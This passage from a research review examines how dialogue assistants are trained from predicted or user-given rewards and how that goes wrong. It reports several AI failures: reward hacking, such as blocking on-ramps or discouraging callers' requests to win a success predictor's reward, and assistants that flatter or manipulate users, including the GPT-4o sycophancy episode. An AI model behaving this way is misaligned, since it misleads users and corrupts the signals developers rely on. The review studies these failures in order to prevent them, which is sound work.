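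Laidlaw and colleagues found more benefit in settings where reward hacking was severe. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy reward was average speed, and self-driving cars raised it by blocking the on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway could move freely. The table shows the true reward in three settings, with higher values being better. The traffic and blood-sugar figures are in thousands.

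| Training | Traffic | Blood-sugar control | Chat replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on each action | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | – |

The penalty on individual actions failed in the blood-sugar task because slightly smaller insulin doses, repeated over time, left patients with dangerous glucose levels. Small changes in what an assistant says could add up in the same way over a long conversation. For single chat replies, the two penalties differ only in that χ² penalizes very unusual replies more heavily.

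These results use the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward in each case. A developer who can't measure success with real users can't choose the strength that way. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula sets it from the correlation between predicted and true reward, but estimating that correlation also requires some true labels.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. In the worst case, their policies did better than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. But they note that the correlation places no limit on the reward in situations the initial policy never reached. Both methods therefore depend on coverage, as the transferred prediction does.

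A limit on drift may also be too loose to stop a harmful habit that is already fairly common. If the initial assistant discouraged further requests in 20% of conversations, training it to do so in every conversation could increase the KL divergence by as little as log 5, or about 1.6. Picking the best of 13 candidate responses produces about the same divergence, so a limit that allows useful learning could easily allow this change too.

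### Ensembles and several simulators

A developer can use an ensemble, or group, of predictors and reward the assistant according to the lowest of their scores. If each of five predictors independently passed a certain bad transcript 20% of the time, all five would pass it 0.03% of the time. But predictors trained on the same simulated labels may share their mistakes. For example, all five would pass the transcript of the caller who was put off asking for the address. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles help, including a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, who conclude in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

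Using several simulated users addresses a different weakness, since an exploit that depends on how one simulator behaves should fail with another. The *LOGIGEN* result supports adding variety, as do the cross-simulator tests, in which assistants trained with a role-player did worse with a different simulated user. But if none of the simulators ever gives up on a request, using more of them adds no examples of discouraged callers.

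### Retraining on new conversations

A developer can also collect conversations with the improved assistant, label them and update the predictor. This helps the predictor score kinds of transcripts that were rare in the original data. If the assistant starts producing conversations like the 35 false passes, computed labels will mark them as failures, and the next predictor can learn from them.

How well this works depends on where the new labels come from. Williams and colleagues collected fresh ratings in every round, and the harmful behaviour still grew because the simulated users kept rewarding it. When the labels are computed, the weak point is the simulated user's behaviour. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator has to remain realistic as the assistant changes. They suggest updating the simulator repeatedly, or starting short simulated exchanges from the middle of real conversations,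 but tested neither.

For the restaurant assistant, retraining would help only if simulated callers could be discouraged from pursuing their goals. A developer could change the program so that a caller who wants the address sometimes drops the request after a discouraging remark, while its recorded goal stays the same. In those cases the computed label would be failure, and the predictor would learn to lower its score for that transcript. For the predictor to learn the correct score of 0.6, the developer would have to know what share of real callers wanted the address and what share of those the remark discouraged.

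## How can signals from real users correct the predictor?

Only the callers know whether they wanted the address. A developer can ask them, but callers may hang up early, answer politely rather than honestly, or make mistakes. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, tried to ask fewer questions and allow for wrong answers.

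### Asking only when the model is unsure

Su and colleagues' reward model starts without labels and learns from callers' answers while the assistant is also learning. Each call must first be converted to a description of fixed length. An encoder network reads the 74-number turn summaries forwards and backwards and averages its internal states over the turns, which gives 64 numbers. A decoder is trained to rebuild the turn summaries from those 64 numbers. Training both networks requires no success labels, so Su and colleagues could use 8,565 recorded calls from paid testers.

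The reward model itself is a Gaussian process classifier, which assumes that similar calls have similar chances of success. It measures the similarity of two calls, d and d′, as

k(d, d′) = p² · exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + noise

Here l sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and p sets how much the scores can vary. The noise term lets two nearly identical calls have opposite ratings, so one careless answer doesn't change the prediction much. The noise term can't correct an error that most callers share. If callers who receive a wrong phone number usually report success, the model will predict success for such calls.

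For a new call, the model computes a score μ and its uncertainty, σ². The probability of success is Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The assistant asks the caller for a rating if this probability is between 0.15 and 0.85. Suppose μ is 1.2. If σ² is 0.2, the probability is 0.86 and the assistant doesn't ask. If the model has data from few similar calls and σ² is 1, the probability is 0.80 and the assistant asks. At the start it asks every caller, and the range narrows over the first 50 calls.

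When the assistant asks the caller, whether it receives the 20 points depends on the caller's answer, and the call is added to the model's data. If the assistant doesn't ask, the points depend on the model's prediction.

### The trial

Su and colleagues compared four sources of reward on live calls from paid testers, training three policies with each. The table gives the percentage of callers who said they had found everything they were looking for, with one standard error.

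| Source of reward | Calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's rating, only where it matched the objective label | 85.0 ± 2.1 | – |
| Predictor trained on simulated users | 89.0 ± 1.8 | – |
| Caller's rating, always asked | 90.7 ± 1.7 | 87.1 ± 1.0 |
| Gaussian process, asking when unsure | 91.7 ± 1.6 | 90.9 ± 0.9 |

The last three didn't differ significantly between calls 400 and 500. Over the next 350 calls, the Gaussian process was significantly ahead of always asking, by 3.8 points. Su and colleagues attribute this to the noise term. As in the 2015 trial, the standard errors leave out most of the variation between policies, and callers can't report failures they don't notice.

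The reduction in questions is clearer. The three Gaussian process models used 454 questions in 2,550 calls, or about 150 per model. Su and colleagues also had callers' ratings for the other 2,096 calls, which the models hadn't used, and compared them with the models' predictions. Callers rated 204 of these calls as failures, but the models predicted failure for only 52% of those, so about 98 failed calls were rewarded as successes.

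The models' overall accuracy was 95%, but always predicting success would have been right 90% of the time. About 5% of the calls the models passed had failed, which is well within the 15% that the threshold tolerates, but the effect on the reward is still large. If the models passed 48% of failures whatever the assistant did, each additional success would earn 10.4 points on average instead of 20. An extra question to the caller would then have to raise the success rate by almost 10 percentage points to offset the points lost for the extra turn, when 5 should be enough.

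Asking only in uncertain cases also leaves confident mistakes uncorrected. When a call is unlike any labelled example, the predicted probability returns to 0.5 and the assistant asks. But the caller who was discouraged from requesting the address makes a short, ordinary call that resembles many successful ones. The assistant therefore doesn't ask, even though that caller might have answered honestly.

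### Estimated satisfaction as the target

Another option is to stop predicting success and predict satisfaction, which depends less on knowing the goal. In 2017, Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, used 200 recorded calls to a bus information service from people who really needed a bus. Three experts rated the quality of the interaction at every turn from 1 to 5. A classifier learned to predict the median rating from 16 measurements, such as how confident the speech recogniser was and how often the assistant repeated a question. The reward for a call of T turns was

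R = 5 × (rating − 1) − T

A six-turn call rated 5 therefore earned 14 points, and one rated 3 earned 4.

None of the measurements refers to buses, so Ultes and colleagues could use the same classifier for restaurants, hotels, laptops and televisions. In simulation, they compared the classifier's reward with one based on true success, in six domains at three levels of speech errors. The classifier's reward led to a significantly lower success rate in four of the 18 comparisons and a significantly higher rate in none. The rates were equal for San Francisco restaurants with no errors, but success fell from 79% to 66% for Cambridge hotels with 15% errors. Estimated satisfaction rose in every comparison, but that estimate came from the same classifier as the reward.

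With paid callers, success was about the same under either reward, and callers seemed slightly more satisfied with the assistant trained on estimated satisfaction, which repeated itself less. The comparison included only two policies per reward. Estimated satisfaction is a useful signal for making conversations less irritating, but it doesn't measure whether the phone number was right, so a smooth call scores equally well whether it ends with the right restaurant or the wrong one.

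### Learning what a reaction means without labels

A caller saying "brilliant" is some evidence of success, and an assistant can sometimes learn to use such evidence without being told what the word means. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) showed this for a learner that sees a context, takes an action and observes a reaction. The reaction reflects a reward of 0 or 1 that the learner never sees.

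The learner chooses a policy π together with a decoder ψ, which converts each reaction into a number between 0 and 1. It looks for the pair with the largest gap between the decoded reward of π and that of acting at random:

gap = (V(π) − V(random)) × Δψ

V is the true success rate, and Δψ is the average decoded value after a success minus the average after a failure. The formula holds if the reaction depends only on whether the action succeeded. Δψ is then the same for every policy, so a decoder with a positive Δψ correctly ranks all policies that beat random. For a decoder that outputs only 0 or 1, Δψ equals 1 − e_fp − e_fn, the factor by which constant error rates shrink a success predictor's reward.

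Suppose callers say "brilliant" after 60% of successes and 10% of failures. Random actions succeed 10% of the time and a good policy succeeds 80% of the time. A decoder that treats "brilliant" as success scores the random policy 0.15 and the good one 0.50, a gap of 0.35. A decoder with the opposite reading gives its highest score to a policy that always fails, but the gap is only 0.05 because random actions already fail 90% of the time. The larger gap identifies the right reading. If random actions succeeded half the time, a policy that always succeeds and one that always fails would each produce the same gap under the decoder that favors it, so Xie and colleagues also assume that random actions mostly fail.

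They tested the idea on handwritten digits. The learner named a digit and saw a picture of a one if it was right and a zero if it was wrong. It reached 82.2% accuracy without being told what the pictures meant, compared with 85.6% for a similar learner that saw the reward.

Later papers weaken the independence assumption in different ways. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets the reaction depend on the action as well as the reward. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) lets the reaction depend on the user, provided that each user expresses satisfaction in the same way about everything. The learner predicts its own action from the user and the reaction. If seeing the reaction more than doubles the predicted probability of an action, the learner infers that the user felt strongly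 about that action.

On data from a real recommendation service, this sometimes led the learner to maximise plainly negative reactions, because anger can be as rare as delight. Maghakian and colleagues added a third state for dissatisfaction and a rule listing some reactions as definitely negative, which reintroduced a little human labelling.

*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) gave the first guarantee for learning from reactions that vary between users. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended it to conversations with several turns. The extended method's total loss compared with the best policy grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T conversations, so halving the average loss takes about 16 times as many conversations. On two-turn dialogues assembled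 from restaurant and film booking data, the average reward reached 0.95 out of 1. The proof assumes that the course of a conversation doesn't depend on who the user is or what they want, which is hard to accept when callers give different answers to the same question.

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the assistant can change the reaction only by succeeding. Suppose a second assistant succeeds only 60% of the time but flatters its callers, so they say "brilliant" after 80% of successes and 50% of failures. Its callers say "brilliant" in 68% of calls, compared with 50% for the assistant that succeeds 80% of the time.

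### Follow-up messages from deployed users

Chatbot users often react to answers by complaining or rephrasing. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people mostly compare chatbots. More than half of the later user messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise. The feedback was hard to collect automatically. GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any.

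Another problem with praise was that many of the praised answers in LMSYS came from conversations where users tried to get the model to do something harmful and encouraged it as it complied.

Liu and colleagues then trained small models on this feedback. For Vicuna-7B and conversations from WildChat, a GPT-4 judge gave these scores, where MT-Bench consists of short questions and WildBench of longer and harder requests:

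| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Favour praised answers, avoid criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini's new answers, written without seeing the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini's new answers, written to address the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Addressing complaints helped most on the short questions but worsened results on the harder ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, so a model that has learned to guess users' unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely.

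Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the judges for such results. They had models revise answers that users had criticised, with and without showing them the criticism. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the criticism and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. They then took the cases where only the revision made with the criticism had fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. It chose the fixed one in only 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 54% for Qwen3-8B's.

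The judge was given the user's request but not the complaint, so in some cases it lacked the information to identify what this user found wrong. Any reward model that scores a reply before the user reacts has the same limitation. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a human annotator and the automatic check agreed only weakly on whether a real complaint had been resolved (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On artificially damaged answers, where the fault was known, agreement was 0.81. The judge still chose the wrong revision or declared a tie in 45% of those cases for Gemini.

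Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only feedback that should apply to everyone who makes the same request, which was 47.9% of what they found. The rest includes cases like a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Such a message doesn't mean that every pasta recipe should be vegan, but it gives a success predictor evidence it was missing, because it reveals a requirement that the first message left out. A developer could use these messages to estimate how often people who make a given request have a requirement they haven't mentioned.

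### Training directly on the follow-up

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a reward model. After the user's next message o arrives, they show it to the model and recompute how likely each word (strictly, each token) of its earlier reply y would have been. The training signal for word i is

A = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier words) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier words) ]

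where x is the conversation before the reply. In their example, a user wants a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. With the complaint in view, "yes" remains likely and the words after it become less likely, so training discourages only those words.

They trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. For Qwen3-8B, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and scores on the four other tests also rose. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but the score on difficult coding and mathematics prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. These gains are modest and were measured only with automatic benchmarks, but they came from data that a deployed assistant collects anyway.

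The method learns nothing from people who don't reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues started with about 20,000 conversations and had to drop 6,000 that ended after one answer. Some of those people had what they needed, and others had given up. The method also has no separate standard for rejecting a harmful answer if the user's next message rewards it.

### When reactions become the reward

Some companies already use user reactions at scale. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give an answer a "Love" reaction. Over ten past updates to a deployed assistant, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.95. This is strong evidence that a model can predict a reaction, at least over the range of those updates. It gives little evidence about whether users got what they wanted, and the paper warns that using the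 reward model alone would give too much weight to positive tone.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 is the best-known case of training on user signals going wrong. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

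Before the release, automatic evaluations were positive, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released it anyway. The user trial couldn't have been much of a safeguard, since it measured roughly what the new reward had encouraged.

OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell from its account how much the ratings contributed. But the episode weakens the objection that the assistants in the experiments by Williams and colleagues learned to manipulate simulated users only because those users were instructed to reward manipulation. The people who pressed thumbs-up on ChatGPT had no such instructions.

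### Correcting an estimate with a small audit

A developer can keep a flawed predictor and measure its error on a random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) worked out the statistics in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For an average success rate, the method is simple:

corrected estimate = mean prediction on all conversations + mean of (true success − prediction) on the audited ones

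Suppose the mean prediction on 10,000 conversations is 0.90, and the developer audits 200 of them at random. In the audited conversations, the mean prediction is 0.91 and the true success rate is 0.80, so the predictor overestimates success by 0.11. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 0.90 − 0.11 = 0.79. If the differences between prediction and outcome in individual conversations have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is about 0.4/√200, or 0.03, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.73 to 0.85. The correction is valid however inaccurate the predictor is, provided the sample is random.

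In this example the predictor adds no precision. Yes-or-no outcomes with an 80% success rate also have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the 200 audits alone would have given an estimate of 0.80 with the same standard error. The predictions improve precision only if they track individual outcomes. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error would be 0.014, which would take 800 audits without the predictor.

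Subtracting 0.11 from every reward wouldn't improve the assistant, because it would leave the ranking of policies unchanged. To change what the assistant learns, the developer has to find out where the errors are. Suppose the assistant discouraged further requests in 40 of the 200 audited conversations:

| Audited conversations | Number | Mean prediction | True success | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
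| Assistant discouraged requests | 40 | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| All others | 160 | 0.90 | 0.875 | −0.025 |
| Total | 200 | 0.91 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

The first correction is based on only 40 conversations and has a standard error of about 0.08, which is small enough to detect an error of 0.45 clearly. Applying the two corrections separately would remove most of the incentive to discourage callers. The developer has to either think of the category first or search for categories in one half of the audit and measure their errors in the other half. Training will change which conversations occur, so each new version of the assistant needs a new audit.

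### What counts as an audit when the goal is private?

Paying someone to read the transcript isn't enough, because it doesn't show wishes the caller never expressed.

A better audit asks callers what they needed, including anything they didn't mention, instead of asking them to rate the call. The developer then checks the outcome against the database. This gives a label that is close to objective, and it catches errors that a satisfied caller would miss, such as a wrong phone number. Callers may change their account of what they wanted once they know what they got. Asking before the call and hiding the answer from the assistant avoids this, but a caller who has just written down "Indian food" is more likely to say it during the call.

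Some failures only appear later, so the developer could contact people after they've used the number or eaten the meal. Records such as returns, repeat calls and cancelled bookings cost less to collect and don't depend on memory. But they are ambiguous, because a customer may call again about something else or never complain.

In any audit, the people who respond may not be typical. If 23% of successful callers and 13% of unsuccessful ones answer a survey, a true success rate of 70% will look like about 80%. Sending more surveys doesn't correct this bias. Paying for a high response rate from a small random sample is usually a better use of money than collecting thousands of voluntary ratings.

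### Should real feedback replace simulation?

Su and colleagues presented the Gaussian process method as a way to learn in deployed systems without building a simulator. The case for this is that real users bring the right mixture of goals and habits, which no simulator has yet reproduced, and that 150 answers per assistant is not many.

However, their trial doesn't show that the simulator is unnecessary. Between calls 400 and 500, the Gaussian process led the simulator-trained predictor by 2.7 points, with a standard error of 2.4. The assistants also started from random policies, and the random assistant in the Cambridge group's 2011 study completed only 18% of its tasks. Paid testers will tolerate that, but a business could hardly offer its customers such poor service while the assistant learned.

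Training on simulated users can also be combined with ratings from real users, which can correct it. Su and colleagues (2018) described each call using the internal state of a predictor trained on 1,000 simulated conversations, but still took the ratings from real callers. The assistant did slightly better early on than it did with the description learned without labels, and about equally well after 300 calls.

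Simulated and real labels also miss different errors. A program that knows the goal will catch a wrong phone number, which callers often can't. Callers can report that they wanted Indian food but didn't say so, a case the simulator leaves out because its users always state such wishes. Replacing one kind of label with the other therefore fixes some errors and introduces others. The GPT-4o episode is a warning about the errors in real feedback, and an assistant that exploits such feedback affects real people.

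Real logs also don't show how a person would have reacted to a different item from the one they saw at that moment, a gap that *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes for recommendation. Li and colleagues fitted a simulated user to engagement records from a short-video platform, then had it rate several candidate items for the same history. A developer could do the same with alternative replies to a caller. The simulated user would be more realistic than one written from scratch, but its ratings would still reflect what people liked and clicked, so the developer would have to audit those as well.

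## Can the assistant infer the user's goal instead of predicting success directly?

A success predictor estimates the probability of success directly from the transcript. The alternative is to first estimate the probability of each possible goal given the transcript, then check the conversation against each goal and average the results, weighted by those probabilities.

For the assistant to infer the user's goal, the developer needs a list of possible goals, an estimate of how common each one is, and a user model, which gives the probability that someone with a given goal says a given thing.

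Of the 1,000 callers who mention only price and area, 300 have an unstated food preference. If, in the user model, half of all callers with a food preference never mention it, this method gives the correct estimate of 0.85. With the agenda-based simulator as the user model, it gives 1, as the success predictor does.

Explicit inference has the advantage of letting the developer change the assumptions without retraining. Suppose the service moves to a city where 1,000 of 1,300 callers have a food preference, instead of 600. If a caller hasn't mentioned food, the probability that they have no preference falls from 0.7 to 300/(300 + 500), or 0.375. The restaurant still suits half of those with an unstated preference, so the estimated probability that it suits the caller falls to 0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 0.5, or about 0.69.

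Inferring the goal explicitly also shows why an estimate is uncertain. A success predictor could output 0.85 because callers with the same transcript want different things, or because the network cannot determine whether the phone number was right. The assistant can resolve the first uncertainty by asking the caller and the second by checking the database.

The list of goals is manageable for restaurants. A caller can want one of five areas, three price ranges and 50 cuisines, or have no preference in any of these categories, and can request any combination of three facts. That makes 6 × 4 × 51 × 8, or about 9,800 goals. But if a caller wants to bring a dog, that goal isn't on the list, so the assistant gives it zero probability whatever the caller says.

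Because nobody can list every goal behind an open-ended request, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose a few possible goals during the conversation and score how well each fits what the user has said. Each possible action is also scored against each goal, and its expected reward is the average of those scores, weighted by how well each goal fits. The model outputs its scores directly instead of deriving them from the probabilities it assigns to text, which often change with typos and length.

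### Learning a reward from conversations between people

An earlier paper, *Guided Dialog Policy Learning* (Takanobu, Zhu and Huang, 2019), tried to learn the reward and the user's goal together from MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 conversations between people about hotels, restaurants, trains and other services. The method assumed that people are more likely to have conversations with a higher total reward. A reward estimator learned to score the human assistants' actions above those of an artificial assistant, while the artificial assistant learned to raise its own score.

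With agenda-based simulated users, this assistant completed 86.5% of its tasks. The same learning algorithm completed only 59.1% with a hand-written reward that used the true goal. One reason is that the assistant received the learned reward at every turn, but the hand-written reward for success only at the end. When Takanobu and colleagues moved all of the learned reward to the last turn, success fell to 76.4%. On a neural simulator that often gave unreasonable replies, success was 19.7% with the learned reward and 18.3% with the hand-written one. Mechanical Turk workers also preferred the new assistant, but they judged it by reading simulated conversations rather than by talking to it.

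Takanobu and colleagues describe their method as inferring the user's goal, but the estimator outputs only a score for each action, with no probabilities for different goals. A developer therefore can't change the assumed mix of goals or see what the assistant is unsure about. The estimator resembles a success predictor trained on human conversations, and it separated good from bad outcomes well, with an average total reward of 11.2 for successful simulated conversations and −71.6 for failed ones.

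### Assistance games

An assistance game trains an assistant while it is uncertain about the goal. The person and the assistant receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the person knows. The assistant therefore benefits from learning about the goal and from holding off when a wrong guess would greatly reduce the reward. The reward doesn't depend on the person's rating, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading the person into giving a good one.

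Until recently, researchers had solved only small games with around ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. In it, a person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

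The assistant's neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. A search procedure then tries out sequences of actions, using the reward averaged over the predicted goals:

R̂(h, a) = Σ_θ R(s, a; θ) · p̂(θ | h)

Here θ is the goal, h the history so far, s the current state and a the two players' actions. This is the same averaging as in the restaurant calculation. Averaging over so many goals is feasible because the reward is a sum over blocks, which lets the assistant predict each location separately. A restaurant, however, has to satisfy all of a caller's constraints at once, so separate probabilities for price, area and food aren't enough if those preferences are related.

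Separating prediction from action made a large difference. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm that had to learn both together built at most 7% of the house, even after extensive tuning. Most of its guesses early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero, which learns them separately, built 27% and reduced the simulated person's actions from about 200 to 158.

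Laidlaw and colleagues based the simulated person on 18 recorded sessions with five people. A model that imitated these recordings predicted people's actions well but built too slowly, while models that only maximised the reward built too fast and predicted people's actions poorly. Combining imitation with planning produced a model that built at about the human pace, which they used to train the final assistant. In tests across different simulated people, the assistants trained with pure reward maximisers did worst.

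Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. When someone removed a misplaced block, AssistanceZero often removed similar mistakes elsewhere. This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a detailed goal from a real person's behaviour, although the participants were following a fixed blueprint and every block they placed revealed part of it.

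Laidlaw and colleagues suggest doing the same with language models. Written task descriptions would serve as the hidden goals, one language model would play the user, and another would judge the results. *CollabLLM* and similar projects already train assistants in roughly this way, but without an explicit estimate of the goal.

Any such method is also limited in what it can guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient algorithms for games that the same two players repeat many times. Over time, these algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best joint strategy. The paper proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable in the worst case, though particular games may be much easier.

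### Asking the user

An assistant can also ask about the user's goal, so that the transcript includes the answer. Suppose it asks the 1,000 callers who have mentioned only price and area whether they have any other requirements. The 300 with an unstated food preference name the food, and the other 700 say no. Simulated and real callers with the same transcript now have the same goals, so even the predictor trained on simulated callers is right about them. If 30 of the 300 still said no, about 15 of the 730 callers who said no would get an unsuitable restaurant, a failure rate of 2% instead of 15%.

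To learn the value of such a question, though, the assistant has to practise with users who leave things out.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) created such users for image generation. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a request. The simulated user knew the full description but had instructions to reveal only what the assistant asked about. The reward was the share of missing details that the assistant recovered.

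Training an 8-billion-parameter model raised this share from 28% to 78% when it could ask one question per missing detail. When the model couldn't ask questions, training made almost no difference, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than guess better. When the trained assistants could decide for themselves when to stop asking, they usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

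In a trial with 76 people and 456 rounds, participants described a photograph and answered questions for as long as they liked. The questions improved the generated image's similarity to the photograph by 0.016 with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the untrained one, on a measure where identical images score 1. With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.81 questions instead of 4.90 and finished sooner, though the conversations contained more words. The photograph stayed on the screen throughout, so nobody had to work out what they wanted. Pranav M R and colleagues didn't measure whether people were more satisfied.

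For software tasks, training agents on vague requests mostly improved how people felt about the interaction. Sun and colleagues, who trained agents this way, recruited 33 people with programming experience for their follow-up study. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions and received an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training. It resolved 71% of the problems, compared with 70% before. Participants liked the questions but also reported more effort, and some complained that the questions were generic or excessive.

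Answering questions can even make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before receiving a recommendation. Each person saw one correct recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement, such as installation within a week. The table shows how often people accepted a recommendation unchanged.

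| Recommendation | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61% | 76% |
| Breaks a requirement | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but spent 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation instead of 81. They were most likely to accept a mistake when it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about. The gap in acceptance between correct and incorrect recommendations only went from 22 to 24 points, so people seem to have become more accepting overall rather than worse at telling the two apart. Some of the increase in acceptance may have occurred because the recommendations followed people's answers and so suited them better.

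Zheng and colleagues deliberately inserted the mistakes, so their experiment can't show whether questions make mistakes less common. But it gives developers reason to distrust ratings as a measure of whether questions help. An assistant trained on ratings could learn to ask questions because they make people feel understood, even if it ignores the answers.

Training with reticent users does not guarantee caution either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with simulated users who describe their needs less completely, and the trained agents sometimes acted without confirmation.

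A better rule is to ask only when the answer is worth the trouble of asking, as it was for the question about food. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues estimate the value of a question by simulating how a user with each possible goal would answer it. On household tasks with simulated users, their assistant satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. When these users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, the assistant often answered first.

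### What if the model of the user is wrong?

The main objection to inferring goals is that the inference is only as accurate as the user model. Small errors can compound over a conversation. Suppose two goals are equally likely and a user's style of speaking carries no information about them, but the user model treats the style of each turn as 1.1 times as likely under one goal as under the other. After 20 turns, that goal appears 6.7 times as likely as the other, a probability of 87%.

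*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in the user model can cause a large error in the inferred goal when actions are continuous, as in steering. However small the permitted error in the user model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is that close to the model in every situation, but whose inferred goal has a squared error of more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that the learner happened to observe, and real people are unlikely to match that construction.

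Their positive result adds an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a goal becomes stronger, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. Then

expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour

where c measures how sharply the probability of an action changes with the goal. Halving the KL divergence halves the bound, so work on better user models pays off.

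Hong and colleagues found this pattern in simulated navigation tasks and in a Moon-landing game, where they modelled the behaviour of ten people. The error in the inferred landing site fell steadily as the assumed model came closer to that behaviour. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when the assumption fails could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

Conversation could easily violate the log-concavity assumption. Callers with a moderate food preference mention it, but callers with no preference don't mention food, and a regular customer who always eats Indian food may think it too obvious to mention. Silence is then more likely at both extremes than in between, which log-concavity rules out.

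An assistant can infer the goal of a user who behaves irrationally, as long as its user model describes that behaviour correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared several kinds of irrational behaviour in simulated tasks and found that assuming the wrong kind harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. An assistant can therefore cope with vague users if its user model includes vagueness.

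Success predictors have the same weakness, because they learn the simulator's assumptions during training. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, people liked the assistant trained with role-played users no better than the untrained one. With explicit inference, a developer can at least check an assumption separately. If 90 audited callers had a food preference and 45 of them didn't mention it, the true share of such callers who don't mention their preference is probably between 40 and 60%. Given the other figures in the restaurant example, the success rate would then be between 0.83 and 0.87.

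### Goals that change during the conversation

All of this assumes the user has a fixed goal. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) draws its simulated users from a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents, where "Mind Changer" is one of the main user types.

If goals change in predictable ways, the assistant can keep updating its estimate of the user's goal. Suppose one caller in ten drops a food requirement when told that nothing matches. After saying that there are no Indian restaurants in the north, the assistant should assign a probability of 0.1 that the caller will now accept any food. Developers could estimate such rates from MultiWOZ, which encouraged users to change their goals and recorded the changes.

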